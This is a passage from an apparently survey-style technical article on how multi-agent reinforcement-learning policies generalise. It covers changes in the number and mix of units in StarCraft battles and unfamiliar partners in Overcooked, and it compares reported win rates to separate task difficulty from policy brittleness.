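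The simplest remedy is padding, which means building the network for the largest expected battle and filling unused slots with a constant. In *ADAPT* (AAAI 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues object that this wastes computation in small battles and still fails when there are more units than slots. Padding also leaves the weights for the spare slots untrained, which contributed to the collapse at 17 pedestrians in the crowd study. Outputs have the same problem, since a network trained without a fourth enemy never learns when to attack one.

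Another remedy is to process every unit with the same weights. ADAPT, the method that gives the paper its name, first turns each observed unit into a vector. A layer with memory updates each vector over time, and an attention layer then lets the vectors influence one another. Call the resulting vector for unit e A_e. The network scores its actions as follows:

score of attacking e = f(A_e)

scores of moving or stopping = g(average of A_e over all units)

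The functions f and g are small layers whose size does not depend on the number of units. The network applies f once per enemy, so two more enemies produce two more attack scores without adding any weights. UPDeT and OPT, two earlier designs, also use attention to handle a variable number of units.

Other methods change the training. FlickerFusion randomly drops units from the input to keep its size constant, which also exposes the policy to disappearing units. Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that this can hurt performance when every unit matters. REFIL repeatedly splits the team into random smaller groups while it learns the value of joint actions, and MATTAR alternates between several fixed team sizes.

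All of this lets a policy run with a new number of units, but does not guarantee that it will play well. ADAPT's f and g, for example, have only received vectors and averages from battles of the training size.

### Three, five and seven marines

Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained policies on battles between equal numbers of marines, then tested them in larger battles without further training. Their comparison includes both centralised and decentralised training. In centralised training, the learning algorithm uses information from all agents, although each agent later acts on its own observations. In decentralised training, each agent both learns and acts using only its own observations. ADAPT is decentralised. OPT was designed for centralised training, but the researchers also built a decentralised version.

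Decentralised training creates an awkward problem for this test, because three marines produce three different networks and the larger battle has five marines to control. ADAPT lets every trained network propose an action for each marine at each step. One way to choose among the proposals is a majority vote. The other, called FINE, picks the network with the highest ratio

F = (highest action value now) / (highest action value at the start of the episode)

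An action value is a network's estimate of future return. If one network's estimate has fallen from 10 to 8 and another's from 20 to 12, FINE follows the first, because its estimate is 0.8 of its starting value and the other's is 0.6. Dividing by the starting value keeps a network that overestimates everything from always being chosen. However, the ratio is only as reliable as the estimates, which are based on unfamiliar inputs in a larger battle.

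| Win rate (%) | Trained and tested with 3 | Trained with 3, tested with 5 | Trained and tested with 5 | Trained with 5, tested with 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT with FINE | 98.8 | 47.2 | 98.1 | 85.8 |
| ADAPT with voting | 98.8 | 43.1 | 98.1 | 73.4 |
| OPT, centralised | 99.1 | 15.1 | 98.8 | 80.1 |
| OPT, decentralised | 99.3 | 13.2 | 94.1 | 20.2 |
| UPDeT | not reported | 39.0 | 98.0 | 63.0 |

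When policies trained with 3 marines are tested with 5, nearly all of the loss comes from having trained with a different number, because the larger battle is hardly any harder to learn. Policies trained with 5 marines can serve as the reference for separating this brittleness from difficulty. The win rate of ADAPT with FINE falls by 51.6 points from 3 marines to 5, but a policy trained with 5 wins 98.1% of the time. Difficulty therefore accounts for only 0.6 points of the fall and brittleness for 51.0. For centralised OPT, difficulty accounts for 0.3 points and brittleness for 83.7.

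The UPDeT figures come from that method's original paper, not from new runs. ADAPT's 8-point lead over UPDeT at 5 marines may therefore partly reflect differences between the two experiments. The comparison with OPT is more reliable because the gap is much larger and Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran both methods themselves.

Adding two marines to each side reduced performance much less when the policy had trained with 5. This is probably because units die during a battle, so a policy that starts with 5 marines also practises with 4, 3 and 2, much as robots trained in dense crowds also met sparse conditions. The step from 5 to 7 is also proportionally smaller. Without a policy trained with 7 marines, we cannot tell how much of ADAPT's 12.4-point loss is due to brittleness, but even against a perfect reference, its brittleness would be at most 14.2 points.

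Decentralised OPT does not fit this pattern. It falls to 20.2% with 7 marines, while the centralised version keeps 80.1%. Both use OPT's method for handling a variable number of units, so an architecture that accepts any number of units is not enough to maintain performance when that number changes.

### Scale and balance

The marine tests enlarge both armies equally. In a second experiment, Zhang, Chen and colleagues also varied the ratio between the two sides. Predators, controlled by the trained policy, chase prey that move at random inside a square. The predators win once they have caught every prey at least once. Three of the methods trained with 2 prey and 4 predators, and the last column adds OPT trained with 3 of each:

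| Win rate (%) with | Predators per prey | OPT, trained on 2 prey and 4 predators | ADAPT with FINE, same training | UPDeT, same training | OPT, trained on 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training numbers | 2 (last column: 1) | 99.4 | 83.2 | 92.8 | 98.3 |
| 4 prey, 8 predators | 2 | 95.1 | 97.7 | 91.2 | 95.0 |
| 10 prey, 20 predators | 2 | 98.5 | 91.0 | 72.0 | 86.5 |
| 8 prey, 8 predators | 1 | 70.6 | 78.4 | 45.8 | 78.0 |
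| 20 prey, 20 predators | 1 | 83.1 | 66.6 | 42.0 | 73.5 |
| 12 prey, 10 predators | 0.83 | 59.8 | 62.5 | 29.4 | 68.7 |
| 6 prey, 4 predators | 0.67 | 32.1 | 75.6 | 33.6 | 76.7 |

After centralised training with 2 prey and 4 predators, the OPT policy wins 98.5% of the time with 10 prey and 20 predators. It wins only 32.1% of the time with 6 prey and 4 predators, even though this game has a third as many participants and differs from training only in the number of prey.

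This setting is harder than the training one, but most of the 67-point fall comes from the policy. OPT policies trained with 3 prey and 3 predators win 76.7% of these same games, so at least 44.6 points are brittleness. With two predators for every prey, a team can win even if each predator catches one prey and then stops looking. Four predators facing six prey have to move on after a catch, which the first policy may have had little reason to learn. (That is a guess from the rules of the game, since the experiment did not analyse the predators' movements.)

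Doubling the number of prey while keeping the number of predators fixed separates the effect of the predator-to-prey ratio from that of team size. For the OPT policy trained with 2 prey and 4 predators, the win rate falls from 95.1% to 70.6% when 8 predators face 8 prey instead of 4, and from 98.5% to 83.1% when 20 predators face 20 prey instead of 10. The win rates of ADAPT and UPDeT fall by 19 to 45 percentage points in the same comparisons.

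The effect of scale is less consistent. At a fixed ratio, the larger game improves this OPT policy's results but worsens those of ADAPT and UPDeT. ADAPT does 14.5 points better with 4 prey and 8 predators than with the numbers it was trained on. The square stays the same size, so doubling the numbers of predators and prey also doubles predator density. Adding units in a fixed arena therefore tests the effect of density as well as the effect of unit count.

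A policy can still work with five times as many units on both sides but fail when one side gains four units. Experimenters who vary the number of units should therefore report the numbers on both sides. To test scale, they should multiply both sides by the same factor and enlarge the arena to match. To test balance, they should change only one side.

The balance between the two sides also matters for policies trained under the new conditions, so it affects the difficulty of the task as well as the brittleness of the policy. ADAPT wins 98.1% of battles with 5 marines against 5, and 86.3% when it trains and plays with 5 against 6. The extra enemy lowers the win rate of I2Q, the decentralised method on which ADAPT builds, from 99.4% to 40.0%.

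### Winning without seeing the battle

A high score on a SMAC battle is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. In *SMACv2* (NeurIPS 2023), Ellis, Cook and colleagues trained "open-loop" policies that received only the agent's identity number and the current time step. These policies could not see allies or enemies, so at best they could learn which action tends to work at each time step.

The open-loop version of MAPPO, a widely used team-learning algorithm, did as well as the version with normal observations on several battles, including one where each army had 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots. On others, such as 8 marines against 9, it did much worse but still won often. The open-loop version of QMIX, another such algorithm, learned to win some of the battles that open-loop MAPPO could not. Both open-loop versions failed on only four SMAC battles, including 5 marines against 6.

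An open-loop policy, which chooses actions by timestep and ignores observations, can work in SMAC because each battle starts with the same units in the same places and contains little randomness after that. In a fully deterministic environment, some fixed sequence of actions is always optimal, so the policy doesn't need observations. The 2017 lava gridworld had the same weakness. A policy that has memorised when to act with 3 marines is likely to do badly with 5, whatever its architecture. Zhang, Chen and colleagues did not run an open-loop policy on their marine battles, so it is unclear how much of the brittleness there came from memorised timing.

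Ellis and colleagues built SMACv2 to remove this shortcut. It draws the units' types and starting positions at random before each episode, and gives units their true sight and attack ranges, apart from a minimum attack range. The open-loop policy failed to learn on any SMACv2 battle. Ellis and colleagues also measured how well a model could predict QMIX's action values with all observations hidden. Hiding the observations raised the error by at most 7% of the average value on the SMAC battles tested, but by at least 12% on the five-unit SMACv2 battles.

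Despite this variety, a standard SMACv2 score measures in-distribution performance. The particular army may be new in testing, but the team sizes and the probability of each unit type are the same as in training. The benchmark includes battles of 5 against 5, 10 against 10 and 20 against 20, so an experimenter could instead train on one size and test on another.

Ellis and colleagues trained policies separately for each battle and found no real change in difficulty as equal armies grew from 5 to 20 units. Win rates were very low when the enemy had extra units, especially when 20 units faced 23.

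Some newer work tests frozen networks on unseen SMAC and SMACv2 battles but allows them several attempts. In *Multi-Agent In-Context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) store each attempt in a memory that the agents use in later attempts. The goal is a high return in the final attempt, so the test measures adaptation.

### The same number of units, but different types

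A team's mix of units can also change while its size stays the same. In *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022) trained agents on various formations of 10 StarCraft units and tested them on held-out formations. The enemy always had the same formation as the agents' team, so a near-perfect win rate should have been possible throughout. In the easier version, training included teams of one, two and three unit types. In the harder version, every training team had exactly two types, and the test teams had one or three.

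Win rates were low on the harder version, and changing formations made the battles much more difficult, even with formations seen in training. A small gap between training and test scores is therefore weak evidence of generalisation, because the agents had not mastered the training formations either. Giving agents information about their teammates' types helped little.

Mahajan and colleagues found a clearer pattern in a simpler hunting game on a grid. Each predator has a strength, and several predators must combine their strengths to catch large prey. Knowing their teammates' strengths helped agents in new teams made up of strengths seen in training. But when a team included a predator of strength 4, above the training maximum of 3, agents with this information did slightly worse than agents without it.

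They also worked out how much a new team member can matter in theory. In their model, each agent has a list of capabilities c and an influence weight a, the weights add up to 1, and rewards and movements depend linearly on both. Let V* be the best attainable return. Adding one agent then changes it by a limited amount:

|V*_after − V*_before| ≤ K · a_new · max difference(team average c, newcomer's c)

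The constant K depends on the size of the rewards, the discount factor and the number of capabilities. The last term is the largest difference in any single capability between the newcomer and the team's weighted average. This limit applies to the difficulty part of a gap. The loss from reusing a policy that was optimal for another team is a form of brittleness, and the limit derived for it is twice as large.

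If a new teammate is identical to the others, both limits are zero, so adding it need not cause any loss, at least under the linear model. ADAPT still lost 51 points to brittleness when a team of three marines gained two more, but the theory does not cover that test, which also added two enemies and used learned policies that were not optimal in every situation.

For mixed teams, the most useful numbers come from *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, in which Duan, He and colleagues (2025) trained MAPPO on SMACv2 battles. Some policies trained only with single-type teams, made up entirely of Stalkers, Zealots or Colossi. Others trained with random mixtures of the three. They tested both on both:

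| MAPPO win rate (%) | 2 against 2 | 3 against 3 | 5 against 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on single-type teams | 64 | 63 | 58 |
| Trained on single-type, tested on mixed | 44 | 42 | 26 |
| Trained and tested on mixed teams | 62 | 58 | 64 |
| Trained on mixed, tested on single-type | 57 | 52 | 54 |

With 5 units a side, the win rate of the policy trained on single-type teams falls by 32 points on mixed teams. The reference policy, trained on mixed teams, wins 64% of these battles, so difficulty is −6 points and brittleness is 38 points. The single-type policy's training included all three unit types but never in the same battle, so this tests unfamiliar combinations.

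Brittleness is 16 points with 3 units a side and 18 with 2. This difference is too small to be meaningful, because the averages cover three seeds and have standard errors of up to 5 points. Duan and colleagues describe the fall with 2 units as mild. They explain that there are few possible combinations and that a lone survivor is back in a familiar situation. However, the policy loses 20 points with 2 units, almost the same as the 21 it loses with 3, and only the five-unit battles stand out.

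The reverse shift reduces performance less, by between 5 and 10 points. It is also a smaller shift, because random mixtures occasionally produce single-type teams. SMACv2 draws a Stalker or a Zealot with a probability of 45% each and a Colossus with a probability of 10%, so about 18% of three-unit teams and 4% of five-unit teams have only one type. Testing on such teams changes how often the policy encounters them, though a team of five Colossi would be close to new because its probability is only one in 100,000.

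Duan and colleagues blame unreliable value estimates. In a driving simulator, they found that a learned value function gave similar values to familiar and unfamiliar mixtures of traffic, which can mislead a policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value. This does not directly explain MAPPO's drop in performance, because MAPPO uses its value network only during training. The network that chooses actions must have responded badly to the mixed teams in the test.

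They then replaced one of the MAPPO agents with a diffusion model, a network that generates a plan by gradually removing noise from a random one. This model learned by imitating successful MAPPO episodes, not by reinforcement. The replacement raised the win rate on mixed teams from 42% to 49% with 3 units and from 26% to 32% with 5. The five-unit result is still only half of what MAPPO achieves when it trains on mixed five-unit teams. Replacing more than one agent hurt performance. The diffusion model had learned from all-MAPPO teams, so each further replacement also gave it less familiar teammates.

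## What happens when the partner behaves differently?

Cooperative agents usually learn through self-play, in which the same agents train together and share the reward. They can settle on any habit that works for them, including one that no outsider could guess. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduce the problem to a game with ten identical levers. Two players each pull a lever without communicating. They earn 1 point if they pull the same one and nothing otherwise.

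Self-play solves this game easily. Once one agent slightly favours lever 7, the other earns more by pulling lever 7 too, and soon they match every time. A second training run may settle on lever 2. If agents from the two runs are then paired, they will never match, although each scores perfectly with its own partner.

If there are k equivalent levers and each run settles on one at random, the probability that two runs agree is

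P(match) = k · (1/k) · (1/k) = 1/k

With ten levers, self-play reaches 100% and pairs from separate runs average 10%. The average is 10% because about one pair in ten always matches and the rest never do.

A reference policy trained with a partner who always pulls lever 2 would also pull lever 2 and score 1 point. The new partner has not made the task harder, so the whole loss counts as brittleness, even though better training could not have prevented it, because nothing in the game reveals which lever a stranger prefers. When the shift is a new partner, the reference policy has learned things about that partner that a zero-shot policy could not have learned beforehand.

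Some games have a choice that agents can agree on even if they have not trained together. Hu and colleagues change one lever to pay 0.9 instead of 1. Agents trained by self-play still settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1, and when agents from separate runs are paired, they earn 1/9, or 0.11, on average. Because only one lever pays 0.9, two agents that reason alike can both pick it without having trained together.

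Their training method, other-play, finds this lever. In each episode it gives each agent a random relabelling φ of the equivalent parts of the game, and it maximises the average return over these relabellings:

J_OP(π) = average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

If the policy pulls lever 7, its relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine equal levers, so the average reward is 0.11. No relabelling moves the 0.9 lever, so a policy that pulls it earns 0.9. In the experiment, other-play agents from separate runs coordinated on that lever, while self-play agents earned 1.0 in training but failed with unfamiliar partners. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes the original proof that other-play is optimal as informal. Other-play also requires the designer to know in advance which parts of the game are equivalent. *Expected Return Symmetries*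 (2025) widens the set of relabellings that training can use.

Cross-play means pairing agents from separate training runs. The experimenter trains the same algorithm from several seeds, pairs every agent with every other, and puts the scores in a square table, with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores in the other cells.

Real strangers would differ by more than a seed, since another team would also write its own code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters for other-play. They trained agents for the cooperative game Yokai with 22 versions of the training program, which differed in details such as the type of memory network and the learning-rate schedule. They discarded the half whose agents played poorly even in self-play. Agents from the other 11 versions scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same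 version and 4.85 with partners from a different one. This result supports testing only across seeds for this game and this algorithm. It is weaker evidence about self-play agents, because other-play is designed to remove arbitrary choices, and one team wrote all the versions.

### Unfamiliar kitchens states and private signals in Overcooked

Much of the research on unfamiliar partners uses Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, move the soup to a dish and serve it for a shared reward of 20 points. Carroll, Shah and colleagues turned the game into a benchmark in 2019 and found that agents trained in self-play did worse with human partners.

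*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy can fail with an unfamiliar partner even when the two don't need to agree on a convention. In its button game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, and Bob has to name the animal. Bob can always do this from whether the bulb's number is odd or even, so he doesn't need to know which button Alice prefers. Agents trained by self-play still failed with new partners, because Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

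To see how much of the loss in Overcooked has this cause, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten with more varied starting states. They had the second group play in all possible pairs, saved every tenth state, and started later self-play episodes from those states. They repeated this ten times during training. Agents from different runs never trained together, so they could not develop shared conventions that way.

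| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, a new partner makes almost no difference. In the other three, training from varied starting states raises the cross-play score by 55 to 102 points, even though the agents never train with new partners. Gessler and colleagues conclude that agents fail mostly because they meet unfamiliar states, and that Overcooked is therefore a poor test of coordination.

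That conclusion is strongest for Forced Coordination, where the gap between self-play and cross-play shrinks from 61 points to 8. In Coordination Ring it shrinks only from 118 to 71, partly because the self-play score also rises. The test was also somewhat favourable, because the starting states came from joint games between the same ten agents that played the final cross-play games. New partners might have led them into states they had not practised.

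OvercookedV2 makes the cooks depend on each other for information. Each cook sees only nearby cells, and the required recipe varies. In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, only one cook can see the recipe, but that cook can press a button to show it to the other for a small penalty. The Test Time kitchens have no button, and the cooks learn only whether a delivery was correct. The Demo Cook kitchens have neither the button nor the delivery feedback, so one cook has to infer the recipe from what the other puts in the pot.

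The table shows self-play and cross-play scores, in that order, averaged over ten seeds. Fictitious co-play trains one agent to respond well to a population of self-play agents, including their earlier, less skilled versions.

| Kitchen | Self-play training | Varied starts | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
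| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test Time Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test Time Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo Cook Wide | about 180 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

(The figure of 180 is the cross-play score plus the reported gap.)

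Replays show that the self-play agents had learned to signal to each other. For example, a cook who could see the recipe would put an ingredient on the middle counter. An agent from another run did not know this signal, and it either stopped moving or kept delivering the wrong dish.

Other-play improves cross-play in all six kitchens, by 3 to 78 points, but its best cross-play score is only 62. Fictitious co-play does better in the first four kitchens but worse than plain self-play in the last two. The gaps between its agents' self-play and cross-play scores look small mainly because the agents also score badly with their own copies. In Grounded Coordination Simple, the gap is about 20 points, but the agents score 64 with their own copies, compared with 154 for self-play agents. Gessler and colleagues used a small training population and suggest a larger one might help.

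Unfamiliar states still matter in Demo Cook Simple, one of the new kitchens. Varied starting states raise the cross-play score there from 36 to 112, far more than either method designed for new partners does.

In the Test Time kitchens, no fixed response to a signal can work, because a stranger's signal could mean any recipe. An agent with memory could guess a recipe, cook it, see whether the delivery counted, and remember what the signal meant. The networks had memory, but the best cross-play scores were only 6 and 23. Self-play gives an agent little reason to learn to test guesses this way, because its partner's signals keep the same meaning from one episode to the next.

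### Building partners for a test

Cross-play partners come from the same training recipe as the agent under test, so they may all play in much the same way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, therefore create test partners with deliberately different preferences. They add a bonus or penalty for certain events to the game's ordinary reward r:

r_w = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ records whether an event has occurred, such as a cook picking up a dish, and each weight w raises or lowers the reward for that event. One player trains with this altered reward and the other with the ordinary one. The first becomes a candidate test partner, and the second learns an approximate best response, where the best response is the policy that earns the most with that partner. Wang and colleagues limit the weights and keep r in the sum so that the partner does not learn to sabotage the game.

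They then choose a varied subset of the candidates by comparing the best response to each, because two partners can behave differently and still call for the same response. For example, the agent has to cook alone whether its partner idles in the left corner or the right.

Wang and colleagues measure variety by recording how often each event occurs when a best response to a partner plays, in a list θ. The similarity of two responses is K_ij = θ_i · θ_j, and the variety of a set is the determinant of the matrix K. With only two kinds of event, if one response has θ = (1, 0) and the other has θ = (0, 1), the determinant is 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1. If both have θ = (1, 0), it is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, so the second partner adds nothing to the test. They search for the subset with the largest determinant, then add earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners.

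The score, which they call best response proximity, is a ratio:

proximity = J(agent, partner) / J(best response, partner)

An agent's proximity with a given partner is its return divided by that of the best response, a reference policy trained for that partner. Subtracting proximity from 1 gives the brittleness, the share of the attainable return that the agent misses. Suppose an agent earns 40 of a possible 50 points with a slow partner and 120 of a possible 240 with a skilled one. Its return is three times as high with the skilled partner, but its proximity falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The overall score averages the middle half of the proximity values, so a disastrous result with one or two partners may not affect it.

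Wang and colleagues found that the algorithms they tested did worse, relative to the best response, with expert partners than with moderate ones. Training with a larger population of partners also helped less with experts, probably because the population contained too few different experts.

Whether the algorithms performed differently also depended on the kitchen. In Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, they all did about equally well, and self-play was good enough. Differences appeared in kitchens where the cooks had to share resources, pass ingredients in both directions or handle several recipes. In a small football game with three cooperating players, self-play had a proximity of 0.20, while six methods designed for new partners scored between 0.66 and 0.81.

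They also compared the rankings of five algorithms with the same algorithms' rankings in games with people. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Models trained to imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

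In Counter Circuit, the COLE algorithm ranked first when tested with self-play partners but fourth of five when tested with people. Testing with the ZSC-Eval partners produced exactly the same ranking as testing with people.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, because rankings of only five algorithms can agree by chance. Plain self-play came last in every ranking, which leaves 24 possible orders for the other four. Four of those orders, or one in six, would give a correlation of at least 0.90. The perfect match in Counter Circuit is stronger evidence, since only one of the 24 orders would produce it, but the comparison covers only two kitchens. The designer also has to choose the events, and people may have preferences that none of those events captures.

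### Testing chosen situations

Averages over whole games can miss situations that rarely arise. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrowed unit testing from software engineering, where a programmer chooses an unusual input and checks the output. Each of their tests puts an agent in a chosen Overcooked state with a chosen partner, and the agent passes if it does the one obviously sensible thing within a time limit.

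In some tests, the right action does not depend on the partner. For example, if a finished soup is sitting on a counter, the agent should deliver it. Other tests require the agent to respond to what the partner is doing, such as by moving aside when it is blocking a partner who insists on delivering a soup. In a third group, the agent also needs memory. It can discover that its partner has stopped moving only by watching for a while, and should then take over the partner's work.

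To check that the tests were fair, Knott and colleagues ran a hand-written planner, which passed 86% of the tests in the first group, 95% in the second and 75% in the third. None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. They had trained with models of human players, some of them planners and others networks that imitated recorded human games.

The two kinds of human model themselves show how much an average can hide. Neither learned by reinforcement. Knott and colleagues tested the best imitation model for each of four kitchens and the planner settings that best fitted the human data:

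| | Planner | Imitation model |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward with 20 test partners | 77.7 | 71.8 |
| Tests of unusual states | 81% | 21% |
| Tests of unusual partners | 74% | 45% |
| Tests of unusual partners that need memory | 53% | 29% |

The average rewards differ by about 8%, but the planner passes nearly four times as many tests of unusual states. An imitation model learns what people did in the recorded games and can fail badly in states they rarely reached.

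Starting the reinforcement-learning agents' training episodes from states in recorded human games improved most of their unit-test results. But their average reward stayed the same if they trained with imitation models and fell if they trained with planners. A designer who looked only at average reward would have rejected a change that made the agents more reliable in unusual states.

Agents trained with a mixture of both kinds of human model earned a much higher average reward than agents trained with imitation models alone, but their unit-test scores were almost the same. Half of the 20 test partners were imitation models and half were planners, so the mixed training probably matched the test better. The whole improvement in reward came from one kitchen, a room divided by a narrow corridor.

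Gessler and colleagues also varied the starting states, and their agents' average score with new partners rose sharply. The choice of partners may explain why this result differs from that of Knott and colleagues. Gessler and colleagues paired agents that had each trained with only one partner, and these agents often led one another into unfamiliar states. Knott and colleagues used the same general kinds of partners in testing as in training, so their agents may have met fewer unfamiliar states in an ordinary game.

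Unit tests can only catch problems that someone has thought of, and Knott and colleagues also left out situations with several reasonable actions. They had first tried games with real people, but human play varied so much that they would have needed a very large sample to learn anything.

### A partner who changes in the middle of an episode

Most partner tests keep the same partner for a whole episode. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced the partner halfway through with one following a different strategy. Kirk and colleagues' formalism fixes the context for the whole episode, so it cannot represent this kind of shift.

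Li and colleagues used a more demanding version of Overcooked, with order deadlines and dishes that can burn. Their agent, TALENTS, sorts recorded partner behaviour into K types before training and learns a response to each. During a game, it keeps a weight for each type. After every partner action, it lowers the weight of any type that made the action seem unlikely:

w_c ← w_c · exp(−η · loss_c), then rescale so that the weights sum to 1

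w_c ← (1 − α) · w_c + α/K

Here loss_c is large when type c was unlikely to take the observed action, η is the learning rate, and α is a small number. The second line takes a little weight from every type and redistributes it equally, so no type's weight falls below α/K. The agent responds to the type with the highest weight.

That floor lets the agent recognise a change in the partner much sooner. Suppose there are two types, each step multiplies the wrong type's weight relative to the right one's by e^(−0.5), and the partner switches type after 200 steps. Without sharing, the odds against the new type have by then reached e^100 to 1, and the agent needs another 200 steps to return to even odds. With α = 0.02, the new type still has about 2.5% of the weight at the switch, and it has more weight than the old type in fewer than ten steps.

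The experiment matched this calculation. A version of TALENTS without the sharing step kept assuming the first partner's type, and its reward dropped noticeably in the second half of the episode. Both versions have frozen weights and use memory, so memory alone was not enough, and the agent's rule for updating its beliefs also had to allow for change.

With 12 unfamiliar partners who did not switch, TALENTS averaged 431 points over four kitchens. GAMMA, which trains with partners produced by a generative network, averaged 323, and an agent trained to respond to a fixed population averaged 195. The order was reversed in the Forced Coordination kitchen, where TALENTS scored 28, GAMMA 41 and the agent trained with a fixed population 70. Li and colleagues suggest that this kitchen requires a strict division of labour, so an agent that keeps adapting to its partner can do more harm than good.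 In the ZSC-Eval tests, this was also the kitchen where agents needed the least skill with unfamiliar partners.

### A partner who is often out of sight

An agent can adapt to its partner only if it can see what the partner is doing. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) restricted each cook's view in a similar game to a window of seven by seven cells. For each kitchen, they tested with 12 partners held out of training, chosen from 24 candidates for their varied behaviour.

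| Average reward | Open | Hallway | Forced Coordination | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 141.6 | 57.1 | 21.9 | 48.3 |
| Expected return symmetries | 101.0 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 48.9 |
| GAMMA | 163.3 | 57.7 | 19.8 | 48.5 |
| GOAT | 165.5 | 61.5 | 19.0 | 77.3 |
| PIP (their method) | 249.0 | 78.1 | 25.4 | 125.8 |

PIP changes both the training partners and the agent. Like GAMMA, it trains the agent with generated partners, but the network that generates them learns from both cooks' combined views. The agent also learns to estimate its partner's position and next action. In training, it can check these estimates against what the partner actually does and where it is, but in the test it has only its own view and memory.

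The two changes work much better together than separately. In the Open kitchen, better partners alone raised the reward from 163.3 to 181.6, the estimates alone raised it to 183.1, and both together raised it to 249.0. One possible reason is that predictions about a partner help an agent little if all its training partners behave alike.

Yang and colleagues also blocked the estimates inside a trained PIP agent without changing anything else. The agent's choice of actions changed little while the partner was visible and most after the partner had moved out of view. It lost the most reward with the partners who spent the most time out of sight. This is good evidence that the agent used its estimates to fill in for what it could not see.

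PIP's advantage is clear in three kitchens, but in Forced Coordination its lead of 1.4 points is far smaller than the standard error of 8.9. The results also cannot show how much reward agents lose because of the restricted view, since the comparison includes no agents with a full view of the kitchen. In a separate study with 66 people, participants earned more with PIP than with GAMMA or GOAT and most often ranked it first.

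### A new kitchen and a new partner together

All the agents so far had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) changed the kitchen as well as the partner. Their agents trained on thousands of computer-generated kitchens and were then tested in the five original ones, first with their training partners and then with partners they hadn't trained with.

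Nearly all the agents failed in the new kitchens even when partnered with copies of themselves. The best agents averaged 13.1 points in this self-play test, less than the value of a single soup, and delivered at least two soups in only 14.6% of episodes. They had trained on kitchens generated by PAIRED, a method in which a second network learns to design levels. The same kind of network averaged 216.8 points when trained directly on the five test kitchens, so almost all of the shortfall comes from poor generalisation to new kitchens.

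Poor training kitchens were part of the cause. About a quarter of the randomly generated kitchens could not be solved, and many others required long detours. The agents did worst in kitchens with narrow corridors or widely separated equipment, where the cooks have to keep out of each other's way.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues then paired the best agents with two populations of 24 partners, which had trained in the test kitchens and varied in skill. A skilled partner can earn points alone in some kitchens, so the researchers also measured what these partners earned beside a cook who stood still and one who moved at random. The agents did better than both, but often only slightly better than the random cook.

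That result is not mainly due to the unfamiliar partners, because an agent that earns only 13 points with a familiar partner has few points to lose. In the simpler kitchens, some agents even scored higher with a partner from another training run than with one from their own, perhaps because a stronger agent did most of the cooking.

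## Which shifts make a failure informative?

Some of the random kitchens in the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge had no solution, so an experimenter can learn nothing about an agent from its failure in one of them. Before attributing a failure in a changed environment to the policy, the experimenter has to know that some other policy could have succeeded there.

### Checking that the task is still possible

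In navigation, the quickest way to check that the robot can reach the goal is to run a route planner on every map. For a round robot, the planner enlarges each obstacle by the robot's radius, divides the floor into small cells and searches outwards from the start through the free cells. If it runs out of free cells before reaching the goal, there is no route at that resolution and the experimenter should discard the map.

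Even if a planner finds a route, the robot may not be able to complete it, because the planner has the whole map. A robot that detects obstacles only within 5 m may have to explore dead ends, and it may be unable to turn as sharply as the route requires. The time limit may also be too short. At a top speed of 1 m/s, no policy can complete a 30 m route in 20 seconds.

A reference policy gives a fairer comparison if it has the same sensors, network, learning algorithm and amount of training as the policy under test. If it succeeds, these are enough for the task, but it may fail either because the task is impossible or because the training went badly. Crowded rooms are harder to learn in, so the experimenter should keep training the reference policy until its score stops rising.

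Training a second reference policy on the full range of densities, from sparse to crowded, also helps. If a policy trained only in crowded rooms reaches 90% there and the full-range policy reaches only 70%, part of the apparent brittleness comes from using one network for every density.

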